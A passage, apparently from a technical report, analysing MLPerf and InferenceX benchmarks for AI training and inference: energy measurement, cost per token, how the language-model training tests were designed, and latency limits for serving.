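A separate meter for every server is impractical on a training cluster with thousands of GPUs, so entrants use the sensors built into the servers. They may instead read the power at a distribution unit that feeds several servers, if all of those servers are working on the job. They should also count the network switches, but may estimate that part if they explain how. A program finds the start and end of training in the log, then adds up the power used by the servers and network over that period to get the energy to train, in joules.

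Neither method counts storage machines, data preparation or the building's cooling plant. Leaving out the cooling plant favours liquid-cooled systems, which rely on equipment elsewhere in the building. An air-cooled server's fans draw power inside the server, so the measurement includes them. Many of the newest systems are liquid-cooled, so comparisons with older air-cooled ones need care.

Tschand and colleagues rejected two easier measures. The first, a chip's rated thermal power, is a design limit and often far above what the chip draws in practice. The second, power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of a data centre's total electricity use to the part that reaches its computers. It describes the building rather than the computers, and reviewers would struggle to check each company's figure.

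### What the power results show

The paper analyses 1,841 measurements from 60 systems, but only 12 come from training, so its main training result comes from a few runs of one test, which adapts the language model Llama 2 70B to a new task. Using 64 times as many accelerators cut the training time by 93% and increased the energy used 3.8-fold.

A 93% cut in time means the larger system used about 4.5 times as many accelerator-hours. Energy rose slightly less, so each accelerator drew about 15% less power on average, probably because it spent more time waiting for data from the others. GPU-hours would have been a fair guide to energy use here because an idle chip still uses a lot of electricity.

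Far more data is available for inference. Earlier MLPerf rounds had shown that new software can make old hardware faster, and it can also make it more energy-efficient. When Tschand and colleagues compared identical data-centre systems in successive rounds, 89% had become more efficient, and 18% had improved by more than 50%. One edge device became 28% more efficient over four rounds while losing less than 1% of its speed.

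The accuracy target also had a large effect on energy efficiency. On the language model BERT, systems that kept 99.9% of the original accuracy did about half as much work per joule as those that kept 99%. Older systems needed 16-bit numbers to meet the stricter target. Newer chips could meet it with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which raised efficiency to about 85% of the level at the looser target.

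The amount of arithmetic a model does is a poor guide to its energy use, as it is to its speed. The recommendation model DLRM-v2 needs only 6% more arithmetic than ResNet-50 but uses 2.3 times as much energy per query. The paper attributes the difference to moving data. ResNet-50 used 0.0087 joules per image, and Llama 2 70B used 111.4 joules per answer, nearly 13,000 times as much.

Systems running GPT-J and Llama 2 became over 100 times as efficient in about a year, but weak early entries probably explain part of the gain, because companies had barely tuned their software when these tests were new. The paper's example of better hardware is a newer chip that was 1.72 times as fast and used 0.38 times the power. That would make it 4.5 times as efficient, not four times as the paper states, and MLPerf had not verified the results.

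### Who reports power

Power results are optional. MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference Delivers Power Efficiency and Performance Gains* (2023) reports that nearly half of the 25 entrants in the April 2023 inference round measured power, and it gives a total of more than 2,400 performance and power measurements. Tschand and colleagues collected fewer over several years, so the two sources probably use different counting methods.

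In his published remarks for 2025, Kanter names companies that measured power but gives no totals. TechPowerUp (2025) quotes his praise for Fujitsu's data-centre power results and GateOverflow's edge results in Inference v5.0. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AI Inference v5.0 Benchmark Results* (2025), which covers Training v5.0 despite its title, reports 201 results from 20 organizations and highlights Lenovo's first power entries. These remarks show that some companies still measured power, but not whether the share had fallen since 2023.

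In 2026, the companies' statements on Training v6.0 were mostly about speed. HPE reported that it had cut the time to train Llama 3.1 405B on one rack from 475 minutes to 50 in the open division, and claimed a tenfold energy saving. It calculated the saving from the training time, which assumes that the rack drew the same power in both runs.

The benchmarking company KRAI published power figures, though not as an official MLPerf result. It found that one test took 30 to 35% longer on NVIDIA's GH200 than on the H200, while the GH200 drew about 510 watts and the H200 about 700. These figures imply that the GH200 used 2 to 5% less energy for the whole job. The difference is too small to rely on, especially as the GH200 combines a GPU with a CPU and the two readings may not cover the same parts. But it does show that a chip can be much faster than another without using less energy.

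The largest systems are the least likely to have power results. Tschand and colleagues reported that official measurements of training power went up to 500 kilowatts, and estimated that some entries without power results drew about 10 megawatts.

### Cost per token

The usual commercial measure for language models is the cost of producing a token. NVIDIA publishes relative token costs based on its MLPerf throughput, but its *MLPerf Benchmarks* states that "Token cost is not an official MLPerf metric". In April 2026, NVIDIA announced that its GB300 NVL72 rack produced up to 2.7 times as many tokens per second on one test as it had six months earlier, and that the cost of each token had therefore fallen by more than 60% (1 − 1/2.7 ≈ 63%).

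This calculation contains no dollars. It assumes that the rack costs the same per hour as before and is equally busy. That is reasonable for an owner who installs new software on a rack they already have, but it does not show what a token costs. For that, a buyer needs two more numbers:

cost per token = hourly price ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600 × share of capacity in use)

Red Hat's MLPerf entry on eight NVIDIA B200s produced 93,071 tokens per second, or 335 million an hour. The table shows the cost of a million tokens at a hypothetical machine price of $40 an hour, and after the two discounts discussed above, the 36% price cut and a spot price 66% below list.

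| Share of capacity in use | $40 an hour | $25.60 an hour | $13.60 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.119 | $0.076 | $0.041 |
| 50% | $0.239 | $0.153 | $0.081 |
| 25% | $0.478 | $0.306 | $0.162 |

The highest figure is almost 12 times the lowest, even though the chips, model and software are the same. Keeping the chips fully used is realistic when they process a long queue of documents, but not when they serve a chatbot, whose traffic rises and falls during the day. A chatbot's response-time limits would also lower the throughput.

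Electricity is probably a small part of the total cost. Tschand and colleagues estimate about 292 tokens per Llama 2 answer, which gives 0.38 joules per token, or 0.11 kilowatt-hours per million tokens. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a million tokens would use about one cent of electricity, before cooling. The model and hardware differ from those in the table, so the comparison is rough, but the price of the machine and how busy it is are likely to matter much more.

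Price matters most when a buyer compares two generations of hardware. By September 2026, NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* listed the new Vera Rubin NVL72 rack at up to 3.7 times the throughput of the GB300 NVL72. At 3.7 times the throughput, each token would be 73% cheaper on the new rack if the two cost the same per hour, 46% cheaper if the new rack cost twice as much, and no cheaper if it cost 3.7 times as much.

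## Training tests for large language models, 2023 to 2026

A full training run of a large language model takes weeks or months on thousands of chips, so repeating one for a benchmark is impractical. MLPerf times a short part of the run instead. Entrants train the model until its loss on held-out text falls to a set value, which takes between two minutes and several hours. The closed division still fixes the model, but the benchmark's designers must also choose which part of the run should represent the whole.

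The first five tests cover pretraining, the longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. All five use C4, a cleaned-up collection of web pages, and set a target for validation loss, which MLCommons also calls log perplexity. A loss of 2.69 is equivalent to choosing among about 15 equally likely tokens.

| Test | First round | Starting point | Training text | Target loss |
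|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | v3.0, June 2023 | Checkpoint after 12.5 billion tokens | C4 | 2.69 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | v5.0, June 2025 | Meta's finished model with a different tokenizer | C4 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | v5.1, November 2025 | Random weights | A quarter of C4's training files | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | v6.0, June 2026 | DeepSeek's published model, adapted to a different tokenizer | C4 | 3.6 |
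| GPT-OSS 20B | v6.0, June 2026 | Random weights | Same files as Llama 3.1 8B | 3.34 |

### From GPT-3 to Llama 3.1 405B

For the GPT-3 test, a task force trained the 175-billion-weight model from random weights on 12.5 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint. (A later MLCommons post gives 12.6 trillion, which must be an error, since C4 has only about 174 billion tokens.) Entrants load the checkpoint and train on about 1.3 billion more tokens to reach the target. Kanter put this at 0.4% of GPT-3's full training. Intel called it "a representative 1% slice" in a statement quoted by AIwire (2024), but Kanter's figure fits better with the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used.

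Kanter estimated that even this 0.4% needed about 100 times the computation of earlier MLPerf tests. The reference implementation required at least 64 accelerators, and building the test took on the order of 100 trial runs and more than 600,000 accelerator-hours.

NVIDIA finished the first round in 10.9 minutes on 3,584 H100 GPUs. Salvator reports in *Acing the Test* that it then cut the time to 3.9 minutes on 10,752 GPUs. In round v4.0, it took 3.4 minutes on 11,616. Each of these runs used between 650 and 700 GPU-hours. Larger systems normally waste more time on coordination, but better software seems to have made up for it. NVIDIA found that 512 of the same chips ran 27% faster than they had a year earlier.

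In July 2024 MLPerf's training group received a proposal to replace GPT-3 with Llama 3.1 405B, whose design was closer to that of the leading models. The task force first tried the method used for GPT-3 and trained a checkpoint on 32 billion tokens, but runs that resumed from it varied too much in how quickly they converged. MLCommons concluded that the model was in a very early and unstable phase of training. The proportions support this explanation. GPT-3's checkpoint came about 4% of the way through its original run, while 32 billion tokens is only about 0.2% of the roughly 15 trillion that Meta used. Reaching 4% would have required training on about 600 billion tokens.

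The task force chose Meta's finished model as the starting point instead. But that model was so well trained that it would learn nothing new from C4, so its loss would hardly fall and a run would have no clear finishing point. The task force therefore replaced the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens and numbers them, with the one from Mixtral 8x22B. Meta's tokenizer has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and the replacement has 32,000. Llama looks up each token's number in a table with one row of weights per token. The benchmark keeps the first 32,000 rows, so a row may now stand for a different piece of text from the one it was trained on. The model has to adapt, and its loss falls in a much more repeatable way.

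The target of 5.6 shows how badly the swap disrupts the model. It is equivalent to choosing among about 270 equally likely tokens, a terrible result for a finished model of this size. The test therefore times the repair of a damaged model rather than part of Meta's own training. The time per step is still realistic, because a weight update needs about the same arithmetic whatever the model is learning, but the number of steps depends on the test's design.

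As in the GPT-3 test, each entrant does only three runs. MLCommons bans searching for better hyperparameters or borrowing them from rivals. Most settings are fixed, and the rest are calculated from the minibatch size.

HPE's open-division entries in v6.0 show how much the fixed settings can slow a small system. MLCommons had given 256 GPUs as the minimum for the 405B test, but HPE's single rack had 72. HPE said in a statement published by MLCommons that shortening the warm-up to 150 steps accounted for most of the cut from 475 minutes to 50, and a smaller minibatch accounted for the rest. Warm-up is a tiny part of a run that lasts months, but here it seems to have taken up most of the time. A closed-division result on a small machine can therefore reflect settings chosen for large clusters as much as the machine itself.

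### Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS 20B

MLCommons added Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a single server, for organizations without a large cluster. It replaced BERT, a 2018 model that had been in the suite since 2020. Training starts from random weights, so entrants don't need a large download. The model can also keep its own tokenizer, because an untrained model has plenty to learn from the C4 dataset.

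MLCommons calls the 8B model a good proxy for larger ones. It has the same basic design as the 405B model, so it is a reasonable proxy for the arithmetic, but less so for communication on large systems. In v6.0, CoreWeave took 16.54 minutes on 64 B200 GPUs, while the fastest entry took 4.46 minutes on 1,024 GB200s. Sixteen times as many chips of the same generation made training only 3.7 times as fast, because a model this small has too little work to divide among a thousand chips.

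Both tests added in v6.0 use mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, which reduces the arithmetic. The design also adds communication, because the reference implementation spreads each layer's experts over 64 GPUs and tokens have to travel to the GPUs that hold their experts and back.

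The DeepSeek-V3 test also starts from a published checkpoint and replaces its tokenizer, in this case with Llama's. In early trials, the model routed the unfamiliar tokens unevenly among its experts, which can overload some GPUs while others wait. The imbalance lasted for about half the test, whereas it would end relatively early in a full training run. MLCommons therefore trained the checkpoint for 50 steps with the new tokenizer before giving it to entrants. The experts are now evenly loaded for more than 98% of a timed run.

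Entrants must use a minibatch of at least 15,360 sequences, and the learning rate follows from its size:

learning rate = 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ × √(minibatch size ÷ 16,384)

The model also runs efficiently with minibatches of 512 or 2,000. But DeepSeek trained with minibatches of up to 15,360, and MLCommons wanted to prevent "hero runs" with small minibatches that nobody would use at production scale. The minimum minibatch size makes the test more realistic for large clusters, but it rules out the small minibatches that helped HPE's single rack.

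GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, uses 3.6 billion of its 21 billion weights for each token and fits on one eight-GPU server. Its main design problem was chance. In early trials the number of training examples needed to reach the target had a spread of about 15%, too much to separate better engineering from luck. MLCommons (2026) describes three changes that brought the spread below 5%:

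- The software had reshuffled the validation text before every test, and the router is sensitive to the text it receives. Every test now uses the same 1,024 samples.
- The task force raised a small constant in the Adam optimizer from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵, which stops occasional oversized updates from throwing training off course.
- All entrants now draw their random starting weights from a distribution with the same spread.

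Entrants also have to complete ten runs. With a 5% spread, averaging leaves a typical error of a little under 2%.

The target losses cannot be used to compare the quality of the models. DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B all use Llama's tokenizer and text from C4, yet DeepSeek-V3, the largest, has the highest target loss. A finished 671-billion-weight model should predict text far better than an 8-billion-weight model that has only just started training, but swapping DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer made its predictions worse.

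### Results from v5.0 to v6.0

The 405B test drew more entries in v5.0, its first round, than the GPT-3 test had in previous rounds, according to MLCommons. In v5.1, NVIDIA reported completing the test in 10 minutes on 5,120 Blackwell GPUs.

Round v6.0 included 24 organizations and 95 different systems, which used 13 kinds of accelerator. MLCommons counted more than twice as many cloud systems as in v5.1. NVIDIA lists the fastest times, which can be used to calculate the GPU-hours.

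| Test | GPUs | Time to train | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,192 GB200 | 7.07 min | 965 |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 8,192 GB300 | 2.02 min | 276 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 GB200 | 4.46 min | 76 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 512 GB300 | 7.43 min | 63 |

The record training time for the 405B model fell by 29% between v5.1 and v6.0, but the v6.0 run used 60% more GPUs, so total GPU time rose from about 853 GPU-hours to 965. CoreWeave's 405B entry was slower, at 9.77 minutes, but it ran on 4,096 of the newer GB300s and used only 667 GPU-hours.

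The DeepSeek-V3 test used less than a third as many GPU-hours as the Llama 3.1 405B test. The ratio for full training may be different, because each test times only part of the training and the parts differ in length. Mujtaba notes in *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight* that no rival chips were in the DeepSeek test, so its results compare only NVIDIA systems and don't help a buyer choose between chipmakers.

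### How small the fragment is

According to DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024, training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours in total, about 10,000 times the 276 GPU-hours of the fastest MLPerf run. However, DeepSeek used NVIDIA's H800, an older chip made for the Chinese market, while the MLPerf entry used the much faster GB300.

NVIDIA measured 6,338 tokens per second per GB300 GPU when training DeepSeek-V3 with its June 2026 software. At that speed, the original pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens would take about 650,000 GPU-hours, roughly a quarter of what DeepSeek needed. The MLPerf run would still be only about 1/2,400 of that total.

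Even that overstates how much training the test contains, because a system with 8,192 GPUs spends so much time on coordination. Mujtaba reports that the same job took 27.6 minutes on 256 GB300s, or about 118 GPU-hours. At NVIDIA's measured speed, a run of that length processes at most 2.7 billion tokens. This is about 0.02% of DeepSeek's pretraining, compared with 0.4% for the GPT-3 test, and amounts to about 43 weight updates at the smallest permitted minibatch.

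For a model like DeepSeek-V3, the benchmark doesn't support the claim in NVIDIA's post on v6.0 that companies can "compress standard multi-month training cycles into a matter of minutes or hours". Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 on 8,192 GB300s would take a little over three days if every GPU kept up NVIDIA's measured speed, and about eight days with the same loss of efficiency as in the test. Either would be a large improvement on the nearly two months that DeepSeek took with 2,048 chips.

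### What a fragment can test

MLCommons accepts fragments of training runs mainly because of cost. In his slides, Kanter says that run times have to stay reasonable so that more organizations can take part, and suggests that only around 100 organizations pretrain such models. Shriya Rishab, co-chair of the training group, said of GPT-OSS 20B that "a representative sliver of end-to-end training" lowers the cost without reducing the benchmark's quality.

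This is a good argument when the test measures speed. As with TBD's short samples, 43 steps can show how well a system computes and communicates almost as accurately as 43,000. Improvements made for the test should also help in longer runs. For v6.0, NVIDIA merged operations and recorded each training step in advance so that the GPUs no longer had to wait for the CPU. These changes sped up DeepSeek-V3 by more than 8% and GPT-OSS by 93%. Overlapping the communication between experts with computation sped up DeepSeek-V3 by a further 8%. Someone training another mixture-of-experts model on the same chips could use both sets of changes.

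The test also checks whether a model can still learn with a faster number format. This became more important in v5.1, when NVIDIA submitted the first results with 4-bit training. Its Blackwell chips do 4-bit calculations twice as fast as 8-bit ones, and its Blackwell Ultra chips do them three times as fast. AMD (2026) entered its first 4-bit results in v6.0. NVIDIA's format, NVFP4, has one scaling factor for every 16 numbers, while AMD used MXFP4, which has one for every 32. Smaller groups preserve more detail but need more scaling factors.

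It is hard to tell how much of a speedup comes from using 4 bits. AMD reported that fine-tuning Llama 2 70B had become 3.5 times as fast since v5.0, but it had both switched to a newer chip and gone from 8 bits to 4. Entrants also mix formats within a model. For example, NVIDIA ran DeepSeek-V3's attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, in 8 bits instead of the usual 16.

A fragment of a training run is much weaker evidence that a number format will work for the whole run. The all-4-bit run by Agrusa and colleagues, described earlier, diverged only after 300 billion tokens, and the DeepSeek-V3 test ends after less than a hundredth as many. A format that loses accuracy quickly will miss MLPerf's target or need more steps to reach it, but one whose problems develop slowly can pass.

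### What it leaves out

Large clusters break down often, but a run of a few minutes will usually finish before a failure occurs. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. If the failure rate is proportional to the number of GPUs, a seven-minute run on 8,192 GPUs has about a 2% chance of being interrupted.

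Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, so a well-run cluster may lose less than a tenth of its speed this way. A badly run one could lose far more without any effect on its MLPerf result. NVIDIA says in its statement on v6.0 that the results highlight its platform's reliability, but runs of two to seven minutes provide very little evidence of that.

Pretraining tests also omit the later stages of training. DeepSeek used 119,000 GPU-hours to teach its model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. These stages took about 4% of the total GPU-hours, so leaving them out would have made little difference for that model. The omission matters more now that AI companies put far more computing into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

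### Training v6.1 and reinforcement learning

MLPerf added a reinforcement-learning test in its v6.1 round, published on 16 November 2026. Entrants use a method called GRPO to train Qwen3.5 397B, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a scoring program or another model grades them. Training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The system has to generate answers as well as adjust the weights, so the results also depend on inference software.

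NVIDIA (2026) compared its new Vera Rubin NVL72 with the GB300 NVL72. Per GPU, the new system was twice as fast at pretraining DeepSeek-V3 but only 1.4 times as fast on the reinforcement-learning test. The pretraining comparison used 1,024 GPUs and the reinforcement-learning comparison used 64, so system size may account for some of the difference. A buyer who planned mostly reinforcement learning but looked only at the DeepSeek-V3 result could still greatly overestimate the speedup from upgrading.

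Koparkar (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* that going from 256 to 1,024 GPUs on the new machines cut the DeepSeek-V3 test's time from 16 minutes to about four. NVIDIA and Microsoft Azure each ran the test on 10,240 GPUs of the previous generation, the largest systems in the round. Google (2026) published ten results from its Ironwood TPUs and from NVIDIA GPUs.

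Llama 3.1 405B is not among the seven tests that NVIDIA lists for v6.1. If MLPerf has retired it, the test lasted only three rounds, while ResNet-50 stayed in the suite much longer. Retiring tests sooner keeps the suite's fixed models more current but leaves buyers fewer rounds to compare.

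## Serving tests for large language models, 2023 to 2026

MLPerf sets two time limits for language models, one on the wait for the first token and one on the rate at which the rest are generated. It does this because a chatbot's answer may be one word or several pages long, and the user starts reading before it is complete. MLPerf's first inference tests could set one limit for the whole answer, since an image classifier does about the same work for every photograph and returns its answer all at once.

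### Two phases and two delays

A language model answers in two phases. In prefill, the system processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token. In decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, because each depends on the ones before it. The system stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value (KV) cache in memory, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at each step.

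The two delays have these definitions:

time to first token = time the first token arrives − time the client sent the query

time per output token = (time for the whole answer − time to first token) ÷ (number of output tokens − 1)

Time to first token includes prefill and any wait in a queue. Time per output token measures decode. Its inverse, often called interactivity, is the speed each user sees, so 40 milliseconds per token is 25 tokens per second.

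Arithmetic speed usually limits prefill, because the system applies each weight to thousands of prompt tokens at once. Memory bandwidth usually limits decode, because the system has to read the model's weights at every step. For a 70-billion-weight model stored in 8-bit numbers, that means reading about 70 gigabytes per step, whether the system is serving one user or fifty. Adding users therefore raises total throughput, but each user also adds a KV cache to read, so the steps gradually get longer.

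Shortening one of the two delays can also lengthen the other. When a long prompt arrives, the system can process it immediately and delay other users' tokens, or make the new prompt wait. One remedy is disaggregated serving, in which engineers choose separate settings for prefill and decode. NVIDIA used it for the strictest of the 2026 tests described below.

### How MLPerf chose the limits

MLPerf added its first large language model for inference, GPT-J, in 2023, and added Llama 2 70B in round v4.0 in 2024. The table gives the limits that 99% of answers have to meet in three later tests. The last column shows the longest time a 300-token answer could take within both limits.

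| Test | First round | Time to first token | Time per output token | Slowest pace allowed | 300-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, server | v4.0 | 2 s | 200 ms | 5 tokens/s | 62 s |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | v5.0 | 6 s | 175 ms | 5.7 tokens/s | 58 s |
| Llama 2 70B, interactive | v5.0 | 0.45 s | 40 ms | 25 tokens/s | 12 s |

At the usual estimate of three-quarters of a word per token, 5 tokens per second is about 225 words a minute, close to normal reading speed. According to MLCommons, this first pair of limits reflected how people used chatbots in early 2024 and what the hardware could do. But AI agents aren't limited to human reading speed, and reasoning models generate a long chain of working before the answer.

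In late 2024 a task force looked at industry research, user surveys and the measured speed of services such as ChatGPT and Perplexity. It concluded that a typical answer has to arrive at 20 to 50 tokens per second to feel smooth. The interactive limit of 25 tokens per second is near the bottom of that range, but it is stricter than requiring 25 for a typical answer, because 99% of answers have to reach it.

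The limits for Llama 3.1 405B had more to do with the hardware, because the task force allowed for the difficulty of running such a large model on long prompts. The prompts average 9,400 tokens and the answers 680. The resulting minimum of 5.7 tokens per second is well below the range the task force had just found users wanted. A good server result on that test therefore doesn't show that a system could run the model fast enough to satisfy chatbot users.

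Round v4.1, in August 2024, added the suite's first mixture-of-experts model, according to insideHPC's *Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google Debut Chips in MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2024). Companies took up the language tests quickly. AIwire's *MLPerf v5.0 Reflects the Shift Toward Reasoning in AI Inference* (2025) reports that Llama 2 70B drew more entries than ResNet-50 in v5.0, in April 2025. Round v5.1 replaced GPT-J with Llama 3.1 8B and added DeepSeek-R1, the suite's first reasoning model, with prompts in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. It also extended the interactive limits to more models.

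### Inference v6.0, April 2026

MLCommons published v6.0 on 1 April 2026. The new data-centre tests used the language model GPT-OSS 120B, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, the video generator Wan 2.2 and the recommender DLRMv3. A new test for small devices used the object detector YOLOv11. The DeepSeek-R1 test gained an interactive scenario with a minimum token rate five times that of its server scenario.

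MLPerf Inference v6.0 had 24 participating organizations, fewer than the 27 that insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* lists for the previous round. Kanter (2026), in *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*, wrongly called the 24 a record.

NVIDIA published these totals for DeepSeek-R1.

| Scenario | Tokens per second | GPUs | Tokens per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
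| Offline | 2,494,310 | 288 | 8,661 |
| Server | 1,555,110 | 288 | 5,400 |
| Interactive | 250,634 | Not given | Unknown |

The interactive total is 90% lower than the offline total, but it comes from a different entry, and NVIDIA's results table does not give the number of GPUs in that entry. The totals alone therefore don't show how much the interactive limits reduce speed. If the entry used 288 GPUs, as the offline entry did, each produced about 870 tokens per second, a tenth of the offline rate. If it used a single rack of 72, each produced about 3,480, or 40% of the offline rate. A buyer planning a fast service would need four times as many GPUs in the first case as in the second.

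The gap between server and offline rates also depends on which entries are compared. On 288 GPUs, the server rate was 38% below the offline rate. NVIDIA's separate figures for its GB300 NVL72 rack are 9,821 tokens per second per GPU offline and 8,064 in the server scenario, which is 18% lower. Nebius, a cloud company, achieved the 8,064 result, so its software, as well as the smaller system, could explain the difference.

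On GPT-OSS 120B, NVIDIA's server figure of 1,096,770 tokens per second is 5% higher than its offline figure. The server test's time limit cannot make a system faster, so the two entries must have differed in size, software or tuning. According to StorageReview, AMD also passed a million tokens per second offline on this model, using a multi-server cluster. Readers can't tell which company's chip is faster from these totals without dividing each by the number of chips used.

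Kanter described participation in the DeepSeek-R1 interactive test as "robust", while NVIDIA wrote that it was the only platform with results there. Both can be true if several companies submitted results on NVIDIA hardware. According to Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, an AMD representative said the company intended to submit DeepSeek results later. Google did not enter its current TPU, Ironwood. The round therefore had no comparison between chipmakers on its most demanding language test.

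### The autumn round, v6.1

AMD's DeepSeek results came in the next round, v6.1, which MLCommons published on 16 September 2026. A cluster of 512 AMD MI355X GPUs had the highest DeepSeek-R1 totals in both the offline and server scenarios, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). NVIDIA's GB300 and GB200 systems had 288 GPUs, so AMD's cluster would have come first even if each of its GPUs had been only 57% as fast as NVIDIA's.

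AMD's summary, in *Posts by Neha Mathews*, mentions entries on single 8-GPU servers and one 72-GPU system for GPT-OSS 120B. It also credits partners with record results, so a partner probably entered the 512-GPU cluster. NVIDIA's GB300 led on GPT-OSS 120B among both 8-GPU and 72-GPU systems, which is a fairer comparison because it compares systems of equal size.

The round had 30 entrants, this time a true record, and Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) describes three changes.

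The first is a test of retrieval-augmented generation, the method behind many company help systems. One model turns the question into a list of numbers, a search program uses those numbers to find passages in a document collection, another model re-ranks the passages, and a language model writes the answer. Earlier tests in the suite timed one model at a time, so they would not have measured a slow search step.

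The second is a coding-agent test for small local machines, which measures speed and accuracy separately. The third is permission to use speculative decoding in two interactive tests. A small, fast predictor guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them all in one pass. Checking four tokens takes little longer than producing one, because the system reads the weights only once either way. The main model rejects wrong guesses, so its answers can stay the same. But speculative decoding loosens the rule that everyone runs the same model, because speed now also depends on how well the predictor guesses.

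### Why one limit gives one point on a curve

A team that enters a server test tunes its system to serve as many users as the limits allow. The result is one combination of total throughput and speed per user. A different limit would change the tuning and the result, and could change which system wins.

In a hypothetical example, each decode step takes system A 20 milliseconds plus 0.25 milliseconds per user, and system B 10 milliseconds plus 0.5 milliseconds per user. B reads its weights faster but slows down more as users join. Ignoring prefill, A can serve at most (T − 20) ÷ 0.25 users within a limit of T milliseconds per step, and B can serve at most (T − 10) ÷ 0.5. Multiplying the number of users by each user's speed, 1,000 ÷ T tokens per second, gives the total throughput.

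| Limit per token | Speed per user | A, total tokens/s | B, total tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 5 tokens/s | 3,600 | 1,900 |
| 40 ms | 25 tokens/s | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| 25 ms | 40 tokens/s | 800 | 1,200 |

A is nearly twice as fast as B at MLPerf's original limit for Llama 2 70B and still ahead at the interactive limit, but B is 50% faster at a limit of 25 milliseconds. B is therefore the better choice for a premium fast service, even though A would rank first at both MLPerf limits.

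Offline, server and interactive results give three points on such a curve, but companies don't always submit all three, and the points may come from systems of different sizes. Two newer benchmarks instead measure one system at many levels of load.

### InferenceX

The chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX (originally InferenceMAX), a benchmark that plots total throughput against speed per user. SemiAnalysis does the testing itself and repeats it as chips and serving software change, whereas MLPerf's entrants test their own systems twice a year.

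Frequent testing is most useful just after a new model appears. AMD (2026) reports that its MI355X became more than 100 times as fast on DeepSeek V4 in under a month, and InferenceX recorded the progress. A gain that large means the first version of the software hardly worked, so it is weak evidence about the chip itself. But a buyer who relied on an early result would have badly underestimated the chip's speed, and a twice-yearly benchmark might have missed the improvement entirely.

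The original scenarios used prompts and answers of fixed length, for instance 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) say in *AgentX* that this misrepresents current use, in which coding agents call a model repeatedly with an ever longer history. In August 2026 they released version 3 with a new scenario, AgentX, built from recordings of people using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

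| Workload | Input tokens | Output tokens | Input per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferenceX, fixed length | 8,000 | 1,000 | 8 |
| MLPerf, Llama 3.1 405B (averages) | 9,400 | 680 | 14 |
| AgentX (medians per request) | 142,000 | 444 | 320 |

SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* explains how the test works:

1. Users who opted in sent their Claude Code traffic through a program that logged the length and timing of every request. The dataset has 393 sessions, each with at least 20 requests.
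2. SemiAnalysis removed the prompts and code and replaced each block of 64 tokens with a code. Identical openings get identical codes, so the data still show how much of each request repeats an earlier one.
3. Another program fills the blocks with artificial text and rebuilds the session, including the pauses while tools run and any subagents, helpers that the main agent starts to work in parallel. About 44% of sessions have them.
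4. The system starts partway through the sessions, with its cache already filled. It then runs for an hour at each of several numbers of simultaneous agents.

Caching greatly reduces the work of serving agents, because each request mostly repeats the previous one with a little added at the end. A system that still has the old KV cache has to process only the new part. Quilici and colleagues report a hit rate above 95%, which leaves about 7,000 tokens to process in a prompt of 142,000. A test with unrelated prompts would require about 20 times as much prefill and would not measure the benefit of the memory and software that keep old caches available.

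Because the AgentX replay uses artificial text, it does not measure the quality of a model's answers. Artificial text would also distort speculative decoding, because a predictor guesses nonsense less accurately than code. SemiAnalysis therefore sets the number of accepted guesses from a separate benchmark. This is a reasonable fix, but it means that the reported speed of entries using speculative decoding depends partly on an assumption. Artificial text could also send tokens to different experts in a mixture-of-experts model than real code would.

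SemiAnalysis put more than $3 million into the dataset and runs the tests on over 1,000 chips, drawing about two megawatts in total. Engineers from NVIDIA and AMD contributed to the release, and supporters include Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI. So the firm depends partly on help from companies it ranks. It has no committee of rivals to vote on disputes, but publishes the code, settings and logs instead. It also says it mostly uses the public serving recipes that customers use, so its figures should be more typical than those from MLPerf, whose entrants tune for the test.

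When the scenario launched, the published results covered NVIDIA and AMD chips, and results for Google's TPUs were due later that year. By November, Koparkar was citing AgentX results for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin.

### MLPerf Endpoints

MLCommons showed a trial version of its own curve-based benchmark, Endpoints, in March 2026, with results from AMD, Google, Intel, KRAI and NVIDIA. The older suite runs LoadGen and the model server together on one machine. In Endpoints, the program that sends the queries is separate and needs only a web address (MLCommons, 2026). Endpoints can therefore test a company's own servers or a commercial cloud service in the same way.

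Each entry consists of 7 to 32 measured points. MLCommons' submission checker divides the range of load into four regions, from a few users to the most the system supports, and requires at least one point in each. Entrants may change the batch size and how they divide the model among chips between points.

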